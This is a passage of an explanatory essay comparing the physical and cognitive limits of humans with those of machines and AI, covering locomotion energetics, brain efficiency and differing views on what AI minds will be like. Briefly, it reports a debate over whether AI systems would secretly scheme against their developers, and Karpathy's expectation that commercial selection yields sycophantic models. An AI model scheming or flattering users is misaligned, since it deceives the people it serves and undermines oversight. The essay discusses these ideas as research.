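| Person cycling | 20 km/h | 0.6–1.5 |
| Petrol car with only a driver | 100 km/h | about 29 |

The walking figure comes from Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2025), in *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*. The figures for the runner and the cheetah are estimates that assume a 70-kilogram runner and a 50-kilogram cheetah. They use a formula for the energy used in running given in Hubel, Myatt and colleagues (2016), *Energy cost and return for hunting in African wild dogs and cheetahs*, and that paper's assumption that a chase takes about four times as much energy per metre as moving at a comfortable speed. The result for the cheetah is close to the 11.7 that *Energetics and evasion dynamics of large predators and prey* reports for pumas fleeing from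 hounds. *Cheetahs, Acinonyx jubatus, balance turn capacity with pace when chasing prey* found that hunting cheetahs ran faster than racing greyhounds and slower than racehorses, which supports using a cheetah speed that may look low.

According to road.cc, a famous chart from 1973 put the energy needed for cycling at a fifth of that for walking the same distance, while Statista's *Energy efficiency of modes of transport* puts it at about half. The cyclist and the walker have the same muscles, so the saving must come from the bicycle's design. Scientific American's *A Classic Graphic Reveals Nature's Most Efficient Traveler* explains that a walker uses energy to stay upright and to take each step. A bicycle's frame holds the rider up, and its wheels keep rolling between pushes on the pedals, though the rider still has to push air out of the way.

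A car looks much less efficient than a leg if only the driver counts as the load, because the car is so much heavier than its driver. Do the Math's *MPG of a human* (2011) gives 90 kilowatt-hours per 100 miles for a car that does 40 miles to the gallon, or about 2,000 kilojoules per kilometre. For a 70-kilogram driver, that is 29 kilojoules per kilogram per kilometre. If the load also includes the car's own tonne and a half, the figure falls to about 1.3, less than half that of walking.

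Wheels escape the limits of legs but have limits of their own, including the need for suitable ground. Statista notes that walking becomes more efficient than cycling on steep climbs. Steps are even harder for wheels. Pulling a bicycle wheel with a radius of 34 centimetres over an 18-centimetre step takes a forward pull on the axle of nearly twice the weight that the wheel carries. If the step is as high as the axle, no forward pull is enough, while a person can simply lift a foot. Cars can outrun cheetahs largely because people have built roads for them, and Rosenberg and colleagues list "extensive mobility infrastructure systems" among the causes of the growth in human travel.

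### Where each limit comes from

Some of these limits come from what the leg is made of. Muscle fibres can contract only so fast. The force a muscle can produce for its cross-section is also fixed, so Weyand (2005) expected faster runners to need more muscle, and more tendon and bone to carry the load. An electric motor has neither limit, though it may overheat.

The limit on walking comes from the design, so it applies to anything that vaults over stiff legs, whatever the legs are made of, but not to a wheel.

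The task can impose limits too. A courier who has to visit ten towns must travel at least the length of the shortest route through them, whether on foot or in a van.

Physics determines the rest. Raising 80 kilograms by 1,000 metres takes at least 785 kilojoules, whatever does the lifting. Do the Math estimates that a cyclist would burn about 800 kilocalories (more than 3,300 kilojoules) on this climb, because the body turns only about a quarter of its fuel into work. Physics therefore requires roughly a quarter of the energy the cyclist uses. The remainder is due to the body, and a better engine could avoid some of it.

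Physics also sets a top speed for travel along the ground. Anything that follows the curve of the Earth moves along an arc, as a walker's hips do. Replacing leg length in the walking formula with the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres, gives a limit of about 7,900 metres per second. Without air, a vehicle that went faster would leave the ground, whether it had legs or wheels, unless something besides gravity held it down.

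An engineer can choose another material or design but cannot change the physics, and changing the task means doing a different job. So only limits that come from the task or from physics apply to every machine. People who expect AI to share our limits are right about any of these, and people who compare AI to a wheel may be right about the others. Even a limit that all machines share may be too distant to matter. The limit of 7,900 metres per second, for example, is more than 600 times Bolt's top speed.

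Studying the leg can't show us which kind of limit a brain has. Weyand's group had to compare running with hopping to separate the effect of strength from the effect of time, and explaining why people forget long numbers requires similar experiments on memory.

### The cheetah and the motorcycle

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski makes a similar comparison in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on his website, Idle Words. He says that a person who met a cheetah before the industrial age might think nothing could go faster. Motorcycles can, but evolution had no direct path to a motorcycle. It first had to produce humans, who then built one. Similarly, he says, there may be minds much smarter than ours that evolution on Earth could never reach but that people could build. He adds that nobody knows the limit, and that the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as a person or sixty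 thousand times as smart.

Cegłowski gives the cheetah example while setting out, as fairly as he can, the premises of the argument that superintelligent AI is about to threaten humanity. He spends most of the talk attacking that argument, so it is wrong to cite him as a believer in superintelligence because of the example. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026), a summary, quotes his verdict that the arguments are "somewhat silly, and full of unwarranted assumptions". But he never says that the premise behind the cheetah example is false. That premise is only that the best evolution has produced needn't be the best possible.

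The philosophy blog post *It's not Intelligence*, on Conscious Entities, uses the cheetah to make the opposite point. Computers switch millions of times faster than neurons, but the post suggests that neurons may already be close to a natural optimum for thinking. It jokingly proposes that we first make a robot that runs a million times faster than a cheetah "and then come back to the brain". No robot could run that fast, since a million times a cheetah's speed is far above the limit of 7,900 metres per second. But that limit is more than 400 times a cheetah's speed, and the post gives no evidence that neurons are any closer to their own limit.

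### Where the analogy breaks down

It makes sense to talk about a top running speed because running has an obvious measure, metres per second, but thinking has no such measure. Cegłowski doubts that intelligence is a quantity that can be maximised, and suspects that human intelligence may be a trade-off. The post on Conscious Entities raises the question of what AI is supposed to become better at, and distinguishes computation, inventiveness and agency, which needn't improve together.

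Running is also less simple than it looks. A cheetah that has nearly caught its prey slows down so that it can turn when the prey turns. Hubel and colleagues found that 26% of cheetah chases ended in a kill, compared with 15.5% of chases by individual African wild dogs. But the dogs hunt in packs and share what they catch, which more than makes up for their lower success rate. A motorcycle would outrun both animals on a road but probably couldn't chase prey through a thicket. Still, biologists can measure speed, turning and energy, and they agree about what the measurements mean, but nobody can yet measure inventiveness in that way.

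Another difference is that a brain, unlike a leg, can invent tools that extend its own abilities. Writing, for example, lets someone with a small working memory multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper. Comparing a machine with an unaided brain is therefore like comparing a car with a barefoot runner who owns a bicycle. Cegłowski argues that intelligence is spread across a whole civilisation. He says that Intel's best chip designers, if stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make microchips again. This is a good reason not to judge human ability by what one person can do alone. It is weaker evidence for limits on AI, because a machine can also use what civilisation has written down. Tools also leave some human limits in place, just as a cyclist still depends on the power of their legs.

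Comparing AI to a wheel also assumes that AI has a different design from the brain, but engineers can build mechanical legs too. A robot with fast motors instead of muscles might push harder in less time and outrun any sprinter, but on two legs it would still have to counteract gravity during its brief contacts with the ground. If it walked by vaulting over stiff legs, it would leave the ground at the same walking speed as a person with legs of that length. Copying a design in a better material removes only the limits that came from the old material.

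Arithmetic offers an example similar to the mechanical leg. An electronic circuit that adds one column at a time, as a child does, works millions of times faster than the child, but it can't finish a column until it has the carry from the one before, so longer numbers take longer. Chip designers reduced this delay by using faster switches and by designing circuits that work out many of the carries in advance.

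## Which limits of human thinking come from biology?

Neurons send signals slowly because of how living cells work, so a machine made of something else needn't share that limit. People can also keep only a few things in mind at once. This limit is harder to explain, and some researchers think it would affect any mind that organises knowledge as people do.

### Slow signals and little energy

A neuron can fire at most about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, according to *Brain Efficiency* (Cannell, 2022), a forum post on the physics of the brain. A computer chip typically goes through a billion or more steps a second, and signals cross it at roughly half the speed of light. The chip is about a million times faster on both measures. Neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, usually fire far below their maximum rate.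 *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts their average at a few times a second.

One reason for the low rate is energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of what a resting body uses, although it is only about 2% of the body's weight. Each time a neuron fires, charged atoms flow through channels in its membrane, and the cell then has to use energy to pump them back.

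Cells could save energy by using fewer channels, but their signals would become less reliable. Channels open and close partly at random, and with N channels the typical error is about 1/√N of the signal. Reducing the error from about 10% to 1% therefore requires 10,000 channels instead of 100, and a hundred times the flow of atoms. This noise also limits how thin nerve fibres can be, because in a fibre much thinner than a tenth of a micrometre, a single channel opening by chance can set off a false signal.

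Thick nerve fibres are faster and more reliable than thin ones, but they take up more space. In fibres with a fatty insulating sheath, speed rises roughly in proportion to diameter, so doubling the speed takes about four times the cross-section. If every fibre were thick, neurons would be further apart and signals would have further to travel. Brains therefore have a few thick, fast fibres and many thin, slow ones.

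Energy and birth also limit the brain's size, as Kokotajlo noted. A newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size. Anthropologists traditionally explained this by the width of the mother's pelvis. In 2012, Holly Dunsworth and colleagues argued instead that birth comes when the fetus is about to need more energy than its mother can supply. Neither of these biological limits would apply to a data centre. Size isn't the only thing that matters, though. By Cannell's figures, a long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, compared with about 20 billion in a human.

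### Is the brain close to a physical limit?

Jacob Cannell argues that the human brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine could be with the same energy and cooling. He puts its power at 10 watts, half the usual figure, and estimates that in 2021 a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI, used about 30 times as much for a similar amount of calculation. He thinks the brain runs slowly because this lets it keep an enormous memory in constant use on very little power. A brain of the same design and size running at a billion steps a second would need 10 megawatts and would get hotter than the surface of the sun. If he is right, conventional hardware will have little room left to improve once engineers match the brain's efficiency, so progress after that should be slower.

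His argument starts from a law of physics, the Landauer limit. A computer that erases one bit (a single 0 or 1) must give off at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature and k is a constant of nature. At room temperature, E is about 0.02 electronvolts, a very small unit of energy. Cannell says that a reliable bit needs about 1 electronvolt, or 50 times as much. He also treats a wire as a chain of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and a signal loses energy in each tile. Because brains and chips consist mostly of wiring, this estimate puts both fairly near the limit.

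*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply on the same forum, disputes each step. Representing a bit reliably may take more energy, but the laws of physics allow a machine to recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell estimates that a connection in the brain needs about 6,000 electronvolts to do the equivalent of multiplying two 8-bit numbers, while the reply puts the physical minimum at less than 0.32 electronvolts.

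Cannell answered that he meant only conventional computers, which turn the energy of their bits into heat. Reversible computers, which recover that energy, may never be practical. He accepted that he should have stated this restriction every time. But the restriction turns a claim about what physics allows into one about what engineers are likely to manage.

Critics disputed the claim even for ordinary wires. Cannell and two others funded a small prize for the best technical arguments about his post, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes the results. One entry considered a thick coaxial cable 100 metres long. With 1 watt going in, the cable loses 0.906 watts as heat and could in theory carry 160 billion bits a second. That comes to about 0.06 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule) per bit per millimetre, whereas Cannell's minimum was about 10. Steven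 Byrnes, another winner, objected that nothing in a short wire on a chip copies the bit from one tile to the next, because the voltage rises along the whole length at practically the same time. The organiser, a self-described layman who had once given a talk on Cannell's view, was much more sceptical of it after the contest. He thought the tile model was probably invalid but still found many of the points about design trade-offs sensible.

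The cable is far too thick to go inside a chip, and the contestant agreed that real chips use 10 to 100 femtojoules, for engineering reasons. Cannell may well be right that the brain is energy-efficient and that engineers will find it hard to do much better, but he hasn't shown that physics prevents them from doing so. Efficiency also limits only what a mind can do per watt. If someone pays for the power, an AI system can use a megawatt, which would supply 50,000 brains at 20 watts each.

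### Why faster switches don't mean equally faster thought

A machine with fast switches may still need many more steps than a brain, because the brain's connections all work at the same time. Suppose there are 10¹⁴ of them and the brain uses each about once a second, which is close to Cannell's estimate:

10¹⁴ connections × 1 use per second = 10¹⁴ operations per second

Now suppose a chip does the same work one operation at a time, at a billion (10⁹) operations a second. Although its switches are a million times faster than the brain's, it would take 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours, to do what the brain does in one second.

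A chip that does many operations at once, such as a GPU, might manage 10¹⁴ a second, which would only match the brain's speed. Thinking a million times faster would require a million such chips, sharing the work perfectly and exchanging results without delay. Memory is a further obstacle. Cannell calculates that a GPU from 2021 was fast enough to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to store it. About 1,000 of them together could hold the network, and their combined computing power could then run 1,000 copies of it at once, each at about human speed.

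All this assumes that a machine has to repeat the brain's work. A better program might need far fewer operations, as a calculator does for sums, so the speed of thought depends on the task and the method. In Cannell's example, a professional player of the board game Go trains for about ten years, so a machine that learned in the same way a million times faster would need about five minutes. DeepMind's program AlphaZero took about 30 hours and needed many chips. It learned roughly 3,000 times faster than the professional, which is far less than a million times.

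Some work also involves waiting. If a fraction p of a job is thinking, and the thinking becomes s times faster, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a chemist spends 90% of a project thinking (p = 0.9) and 10% waiting for reactions. If the thinking became a million times faster (s = 1,000,000), the project would go only about ten times faster, because the reactions would take as long as before.

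### Ten bits per second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, of the California Institute of Technology, found that human behaviour uses almost none of the information that neurons can carry, which suggests that slow neurons are not what holds people back. They measured behaviour in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits a second. Typists slow down sharply when the text is a random string of letters.

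Slow fingers don't seem to be the explanation. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it. A record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. There are about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor took in 65 bits at about 12 bits per second. Zheng and Meister collected similar figures for many other activities:

| Activity | Bits per second |
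|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | 7 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

"About 10" is a loose description, since some of the rates are three to five times higher. But the paper tries to explain a much larger gap. The light-sensitive cells for colour vision in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, roughly a hundred million times a typist's output. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person.

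The figure of 10 bits per second also deliberately excludes a lot. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that it measures how quickly a person settles the outcome of a task. When someone types, hitting a different key counts, but hitting the same key harder doesn't, because the text stays the same. So the figure isn't the rate at which the brain processes information. Recognising a face or keeping the body upright takes an enormous amount of processing, and very little of it is counted.

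Zheng and Meister reject the idea that noisy neurons could explain the gap. A single fibre in the optic nerve can signal an event to within a millisecond, and one neuron in a monkey's cortex can tell two images apart as well as the whole monkey can. They think a large part of the explanation is that the senses handle thousands of signals in parallel, whereas thought proceeds one step at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, though examining them all at once would give a player a great advantage.

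One possible reason is evolutionary. The first brains steered simple animals towards food, and an animal can only be in one place and move one way at a time. If abstract thought later reused the same machinery, it may have inherited this limit. Zheng and Meister admit that this doesn't explain how neurons produce the limit. If the account is right, the limit comes from the brain's design and history, and engineers would have no reason to copy it.

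### Four items and one task at a time

The best-known limit on human thinking is the size of working memory. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller noted that people can repeat back only about seven random digits. They do worse with pictures. In a standard experiment, volunteers see several coloured squares, wait a moment, and then say whether the square in one position has changed colour. Their accuracy drops sharply beyond four or five squares.

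People also struggle to do two demanding things at once. If two signals arrive a fraction of a second apart and each needs its own response, the second response is delayed. Practised activities such as walking interfere much less with other tasks, so most people can walk and talk at the same time.

Frankland, Webb and colleagues argue in *No Coincidence, George* that the brain's limits, which are surprisingly small given how many neurons it has, result from its ability to deal with new situations. Suppose a brain has to represent objects that vary in colour, position and shape, with ten possibilities for each. It would need 1,000 codes to give every combination its own, but only 30 if it had one for each colour, position and shape and combined them. Combining codes is much easier to learn, and it lets the brain represent a green star at the top left even if the person has never seen one.

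The difficulty comes when several objects are present. If a red square is on the left and a blue one is on the right, the codes for red, blue, left and right are all active, but they don't show which colour goes with which side. The brain has to form temporary links between the codes. With more objects, more links depend on the same few codes, and it becomes easier to retrieve the wrong one. Similar things also have similar codes, which helps people apply what they know about red to orange but makes the two easier to confuse. Separate codes for every combination would prevent these errors, but they wouldn't help with anything new.

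Long practice can create such codes for particular combinations. Someone who knows the dates 1066 and 1945 can remember those eight digits as two items. This eases the limit only for familiar material.

Some evidence supports the theory. In an earlier version, Frankland, Webb and Cohen say that one model predicts the errors and response times in classic working-memory tasks and explains why people can count only a few objects at a glance. The abstract of a later version of *No Coincidence, George* lists the number of tasks people can do at once as another limit of the same kind. Other researchers look for the cause in learning. In *Learning imposes a bottleneck beyond anatomical constraints*, Sathe, Pavlick and Frank distinguish "hard" limits that come from anatomy from "soft" ones that come from computation, and conclude that learning adds a limit beyond those set by anatomy.

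Frankland and his colleagues believe the trade-off applies to artificial systems as well as biological ones. But they define it for codes of a fixed length, and a system with longer codes could keep more items apart before it confused them. If they are right, a machine that reuses its codes will also have a limit, but not necessarily four items. Experiments are needed to find the limit in current AI models.

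### Why people forget

In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorized lists of meaningless syllables and later measured how much faster he could relearn them. After an hour, relearning took about 44% less time than the original learning, after a day about a third less, and after a month about a fifth less. Most forgetting happens early, and what remains after the first day fades slowly.

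Estimates differ on whether the brain could run out of room for memories, which is one possible reason for forgetting. Zheng and Meister calculate that the brain's connections could store up to 50 terabytes, although they regard this as a large overestimate. Somebody who took in 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes, which would leave plenty of space. Cannell includes the whole stream of images reaching the eyes and, even after compression, gets about 10¹⁵ bits in a lifetime, roughly what he thinks the brain can store. His estimate of the input is about 30,000 times theirs because they count only what a person can notice and recall. Nobody has shown how much of the remaining input leaves a lasting trace.

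Forgetting may also be useful. In 1991, John Anderson and Lael Schooler studied the words in newspaper headlines and found that the longer a word had been absent, the less likely it was to appear the next day. The decline resembled the curve of human forgetting, so people may remember best what they are most likely to need. Shared storage can also cause forgetting. Artificial networks often lose old skills when developers train them on new ones, because the new training changes the same weights. This happens without living tissue, so biology can explain only part of human forgetting.

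### One lifetime and one brain

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, the psychologist Tom Griffiths (2020) tries to explain human intelligence as a whole by three limits. People have limited time, because everything they learn has to fit into less than a million hours. They have limited computation, because each person has one brain and can't add another. And they have limited communication, because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another.

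He argues that each limit produced abilities that seem typical of intelligence. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger wouldn't have survived, so people learn quickly from a few. They can do this because they start with useful expectations, some of which evolution supplied. Because each person has only one brain, people divide hard problems into parts. A person solving a Rubik's cube might first complete one side and then work on the rest. Any cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer. The fastest methods people use take around 50, but a short booklet can explain them. Since people can't copy their knowledge directly, they need language, teaching and writing to pass it on.

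Machines are less constrained than human brains. Griffiths calculates that one person would have to speak continuously for over 5,000 years to say all the text used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Engineers can also add more chips or copy a trained system. Griffiths concludes that AI systems without the human limits may lack the traits those limits produced, and that this wouldn't make them less intelligent. He expects machines to be more like humans when they face the same limits, as a space probe does when it has to act alone with little power and slow communications.

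This theory of why human abilities exist fits them well, but fitting known facts is easier than predicting new ones. It also leaves open how far a machine could acquire human habits in another way, such as by learning from what people have written.

### What digital systems gain from copying

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks the third of these limits matters most. His 2022 paper, *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, described computation in hardware like the brain as "mortal". Every brain has slightly different cells and wiring, so its connection strengths would be useless in another brain, and what a person knows dies with them unless they have taught it to someone. Digital computers all treat 0s and 1s the same way, so a neural network's weights can run on any suitable computer and survive if the first one breaks. This requires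 more energy, because engineers have to make each part behave exactly as designed.

Exact copies of a network can also learn together. Suppose 1,000 copies are each trained on different documents. Each copy computes how its weights should change, the system averages the changes, and every copy then makes the same adjustment. Every copy has then learned from all 1,000 sets of documents. Hinton has compared this to a group of 10,000 people in which everybody knows something as soon as one of them learns it.

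Speech transmits information much more slowly than a data link. A network with a trillion 8-bit weights contains 8 trillion bits. At 39 bits per second, the rate Zheng and Meister give for speech, reading them aloud would take about 6,500 years. A data link carrying 100 billion bits per second would take 80 seconds. This comparison somewhat overstates the machine's advantage, because a student doesn't need every connection in a teacher's brain to learn what the teacher knows.

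Copying has other drawbacks. It works only between networks of the same design; otherwise, one network has to learn from another's answers, as a student does. The copies also share the same mistakes, so a thousand of them can't replace a thousand people with different training. And when the weights are fixed after training, what one copy learns in a conversation doesn't automatically reach the others. For now, copying helps mainly during training, but it still removes a limit that every human has.

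### Problems that are hard for everyone

Some limits apply to any mind, whatever it is made of. Imagine a lock with 60 switches, each up or down, that opens for only one setting, with no clues to which. There are 2⁶⁰ settings. A computer that tries a billion a second could take about 37 years to find the right one, and one a million times faster could take about 19 minutes. But 20 more switches would multiply the number of settings by about a million, and the faster computer could again take nearly four decades. When each added part doubles the work of solving a problem, even an enormously faster computer can handle only a few more parts in the same time.

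Mathematicians have proved that some problems grow this way whatever method one uses. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved it for the problem of working out who can force a win from a given chess position, on boards of any size. Their result concerns the hardest positions on ever larger boards, so it doesn't show how well a person or a program can play on the usual 64 squares. Many positions are easy, and a good move is often enough when a player can't find the perfect one.

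The amount of computation that planning requires also weakens one part of Griffiths's argument. He says a system with enough computation wouldn't need to divide problems into parts, because it could plan all the way to its final goal. But chess offers about 30 possible moves in each position, so a player who examines every possibility would need to be a million times faster to look about four moves further ahead, counting both sides' moves. Go offers even more choices, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the game's greatest players in 2016, relied on learned judgements of which moves and positions looked promising. Machines need shortcuts too, although not necessarily the ones people use. Go experts told a journalist in 2017 that some of the new programs' moves seemed alien because the experts couldn't see their purpose.

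## Does the way AI is made push it towards human thinking or away from it?

The Go programs whose moves seemed alien had learnt largely by playing against themselves. LLMs first learn from what people have written, which might make them think more like people. Researchers disagree about whether it does, and the argument often begins with a claim about how many kinds of mind there could be.

### The space of possible minds

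In 1984 the philosopher Aaron Sloman published a paper called "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) describes this space as containing the minds that have arisen on Earth, those of any extraterrestrials, those that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build. Human minds are a small part of it. Humans are one species, and their genes must be compatible for them to have children together, so they all grow brains of the same basic design. The word "AI" doesn't refer to any single design.

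Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that it was therefore a mistake to ask what "AIs" will do, as if they were one kind of thing. He thought two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. If we consider only minds that a trillion bits can specify, there could be as many as 2 to the power of a trillion of them. Each one is a chance for a claim about all minds to be false, or for a claim that at least one mind does something to be true.

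The warning is a good reply to anyone who says that no machine could ever do something because minds don't work like that. The huge number of possible minds is weaker evidence of variety than it seems. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats minds as software and argues that there are infinitely many. But if minds are software, two programs that differ only in whether they remember the number 7 or the number 8 are different minds, so there could be infinitely many minds without one that thinks in an unfamiliar way. Animals are better evidence of variety. An octopus, for example, has most of its neurons in its arms.

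### From possible minds to actual ones

The fact that most possible minds are strange doesn't show that the ones we build will be. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Jacob Cannell, whose estimates of the brain's efficiency came up earlier, attributes this inference to Yudkowsky and rejects it. He says Yudkowsky expects AI designs to be "something like random rolls" from a vast alien landscape. Yudkowsky's 2008 warning doesn't depend on that expectation. In it, he told people to work out what a mind will do from how that particular mind is built.

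The step fails unless we also know which minds training tends to produce. Imagine a million possible designs, of which ten are human-like. If training picked one at random, the chance of a human-like result would be 1 in 100,000. If training were a million times more likely to produce each human-like design than each of the others, the chance would be

(10 × 1,000,000) / (10 × 1,000,000 + 999,990) ≈ 91%

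The number of designs is the same in both cases. Only the claim about training has changed.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticise a similar argument about whether AI systems would secretly scheme against their developers. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, they point out that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks memorise their training examples and fail on everything else. For example, a rule might give a yes or no answer for each of the 1,024 settings of ten switches. A network that has learnt half of the answers could fill in the other half in 2⁵¹² ways, only one of which is completely right. A random choice among them would do no better than a coin toss on new settings, but real networks often do far better than that on new examples. Belrose and Pope say the argument misuses the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome of a random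 process the same probability. Training changes a network's weights step by step, and it reaches some solutions much more easily than others.

According to a summary of his *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope also expects AI systems to occupy only a small corner of the space of possible minds, as humans do. He compares them to real-life data, which usually fill a tiny part of the space open to them. Photographs, for example, are a small fraction of all possible arrangements of coloured dots, so dots coloured at random almost never form a picture of anything. This is a good reason to expect AI systems to resemble one another, and so far they do. Nearly all leading LLMs are variants of one network design, the transformer, and learn from much the same text. But they could be alike without being like us. To argue that they will resemble humans too, Pope relies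 on the further point that they learn mostly from human writing.

### What human writing passes on

Cannell gives this point even more weight, and holds that training on human data makes AI human-like. People's thoughts shape what they write, so a network can predict the writing better if it captures something of the thoughts. To guess how an angry letter continues, it helps to represent what the writer is angry about and what angry people tend to say next. Training on trillions of words strengthens whatever improves the network's predictions. If Cannell is right, models should pick up human mistakes along with human knowledge. Researchers have looked for human biases in them.

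But a network can learn to produce human-like writing without using a human-like process. Anthropic's model described the school method of addition but used a different one. Writing also leaves out much of what people do when they think. People recognise a friend's face without knowing how they do it, so they can't write the process down.

Predicting text is also a different task from writing it. Yudkowsky points out that someone who publishes a table of measurements only has to copy them from an instrument, while a network that predicted the table perfectly would have to work out the results. Training therefore rewards some abilities that the writers never had. This pushes AI away from human thinking even when people wrote all of the training text, though it is unclear how much the effect matters, because no network comes close to perfect prediction.

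Not every likeness has to come from the text, either. Networks trained without any text can develop internal representations partly like those in brains, perhaps because both have to deal with the same world. So even where models resemble people, human data may explain less of the resemblance than Cannell thinks.

### Ghosts, not animals

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, thinks LLMs are a new kind of intelligence with human roots. In *The space of minds* (2025), he says that animals and LLMs differ in what they are made of and how they learn, but most importantly in what shaped them. Evolution shaped animals to survive and reproduce in a dangerous physical world. This gave them fear, anger and curiosity, and gave social species many mechanisms for telling friends from enemies.

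An LLM goes through a different kind of selection, which Karpathy calls commercial evolution. It is trained first and most heavily to predict human text, which lets it imitate almost any writer. Reinforcement learning then adapts it to tasks that developers can score. Finally, companies test versions on many users and favour the ones that bring people back each day. Karpathy expects this last step to produce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

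He also uses selection to explain why LLMs can be brilliant at one task and poor at another. An animal that fails at any one of many tasks may die, so evolution makes animals fairly competent at all of them. A model faces no comparable threat when it miscounts the r's in "strawberry", a mistake LLMs were once well known for.

In *AGI is still a decade away*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy says developers are building "ghosts or spirits" and not animals, because they train AI to imitate what people have put on the internet. He thinks developers can make these systems more animal-like over time, and would like to see that happen.

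His account explains why people can find the same system both familiar and odd. It is less convincing as a forecast, because he doesn't measure how strong each pressure is. The contrast with animals is also a little too sharp, since humans have always depended on the approval of others, and a person who flatters the boss is responding to a similar incentive.

### Does human-like thought need a brain?

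Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, thinks the material an AI is made of matters more than its training. *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website The Technium, argues that there are many kinds of thinking and that each animal has its own mixture, so intelligence isn't a ladder with mice near the bottom and geniuses near the top. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is much worse at other things. Kelly expects engineers to invent kinds of thinking that don't exist in nature, just as they invented a kind of flying that no bird uses.

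Kelly accepts Turing's point that any digital computer can mimic any other if it has enough memory and time. But real machines have limited amounts of both, so he argues that what a machine is made of affects which kinds of thinking it can do well at a useful speed. He concludes that only something like living brain tissue will produce very human-like thought, and that large minds made of silicon will be unlike ours. Engineers could try to grow such tissue, but the closer they got to a real brain, the less reason there would be to grow one, since people can already produce a human brain by having a baby.

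The blogger Kaura replied to Kelly in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*. Kaura argues, much as Rapaport did, that a machine can get things done without copying a brain, but grants that people may always do human-style reasoning more efficiently than a silicon computer.

Kaura also disputes Kelly's claim that a mind good at everything must be worse at each thing than a specialist. People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, which would be surprising if strength in one ability meant weakness in the rest. Human brains also had to solve problems that have little to do with reasoning, such as getting along in a group, where being likeable can help more than being right. A machine could do without those social skills and be no worse at engineering. This part of the reply is speculative, because nobody knows what trade-offs a machine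 would face instead.

The two writers disagree less than they seem to about whether AI will think differently. Kelly expects AI minds to be unfamiliar and considers this their main benefit, while Kaura accepts that they may be unfamiliar but denies that this will hold them back. Kelly's claim about tissue is the weakest part of his case. Time and memory do matter, but he doesn't explain why a different material would make human-like thinking impractical and not just somewhat slower or more memory-intensive. Some human-like thinking has turned out to need little of either, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku reasoned about preeclampsia roughly as a doctor does.

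### Human algorithms without human motives

Steven Byrnes, who won one of the prizes for criticism of Cannell's work on brain efficiency, studies what AI would be like if it worked more like a brain. *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* sets out where he and Cannell agree and disagree. Both look to neuroscience for clues about future AI. But Byrnes expects that the AI that matters most in the end will be a later kind than today's LLMs, with learning algorithms closer to the brain's.

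In his view, large parts of the brain, including the cortex, acquire nearly all their knowledge during life. Other parts, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contain inborn drives such as hunger, pain and an interest in other people. Engineers could copy how the learning parts work and replace the drives with a reward they choose. The resulting AI might learn physics much as a person does but have no interest in friendship or food.

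This point is mainly about what such a system would want, but wants also influence thinking. Babies pay special attention to faces and voices, which helps them learn to talk and to guess what others intend. A system with the same learning algorithm but no such interest would pay attention to other things and could end up with different knowledge. So even if Byrnes is right about how AI will develop, human-like algorithms may not be enough to produce human-like thinking.

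A commenter who debated with the writer Venkatesh Rao thinks AI will eventually run essentially the same algorithms as the mathematician John von Neumann's brain, but 100 times faster. Unlike von Neumann, such a system could be copied exactly, a difference that Hinton emphasises.

### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks LLMs lack the most basic thing people and animals share, which is learning from the results of their actions. He told Patel in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end* (2025) that an LLM instead learns what a person wrote in a given situation. In his view, this teaches it to predict what people would say, but not what would happen. He also thinks an LLM has no goal in the world that would make one answer better than another, so it has nothing to check its answers against.

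The other gap comes after training, when models stop learning. "Their weights never change," Sutton says in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026), an interview with him and his former student Khurram Javed. Javed contrasts this with people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are and can no longer walk. Over two or three years, they can learn to walk again by watching their feet, even though their brains had relied on the lost sense for decades.

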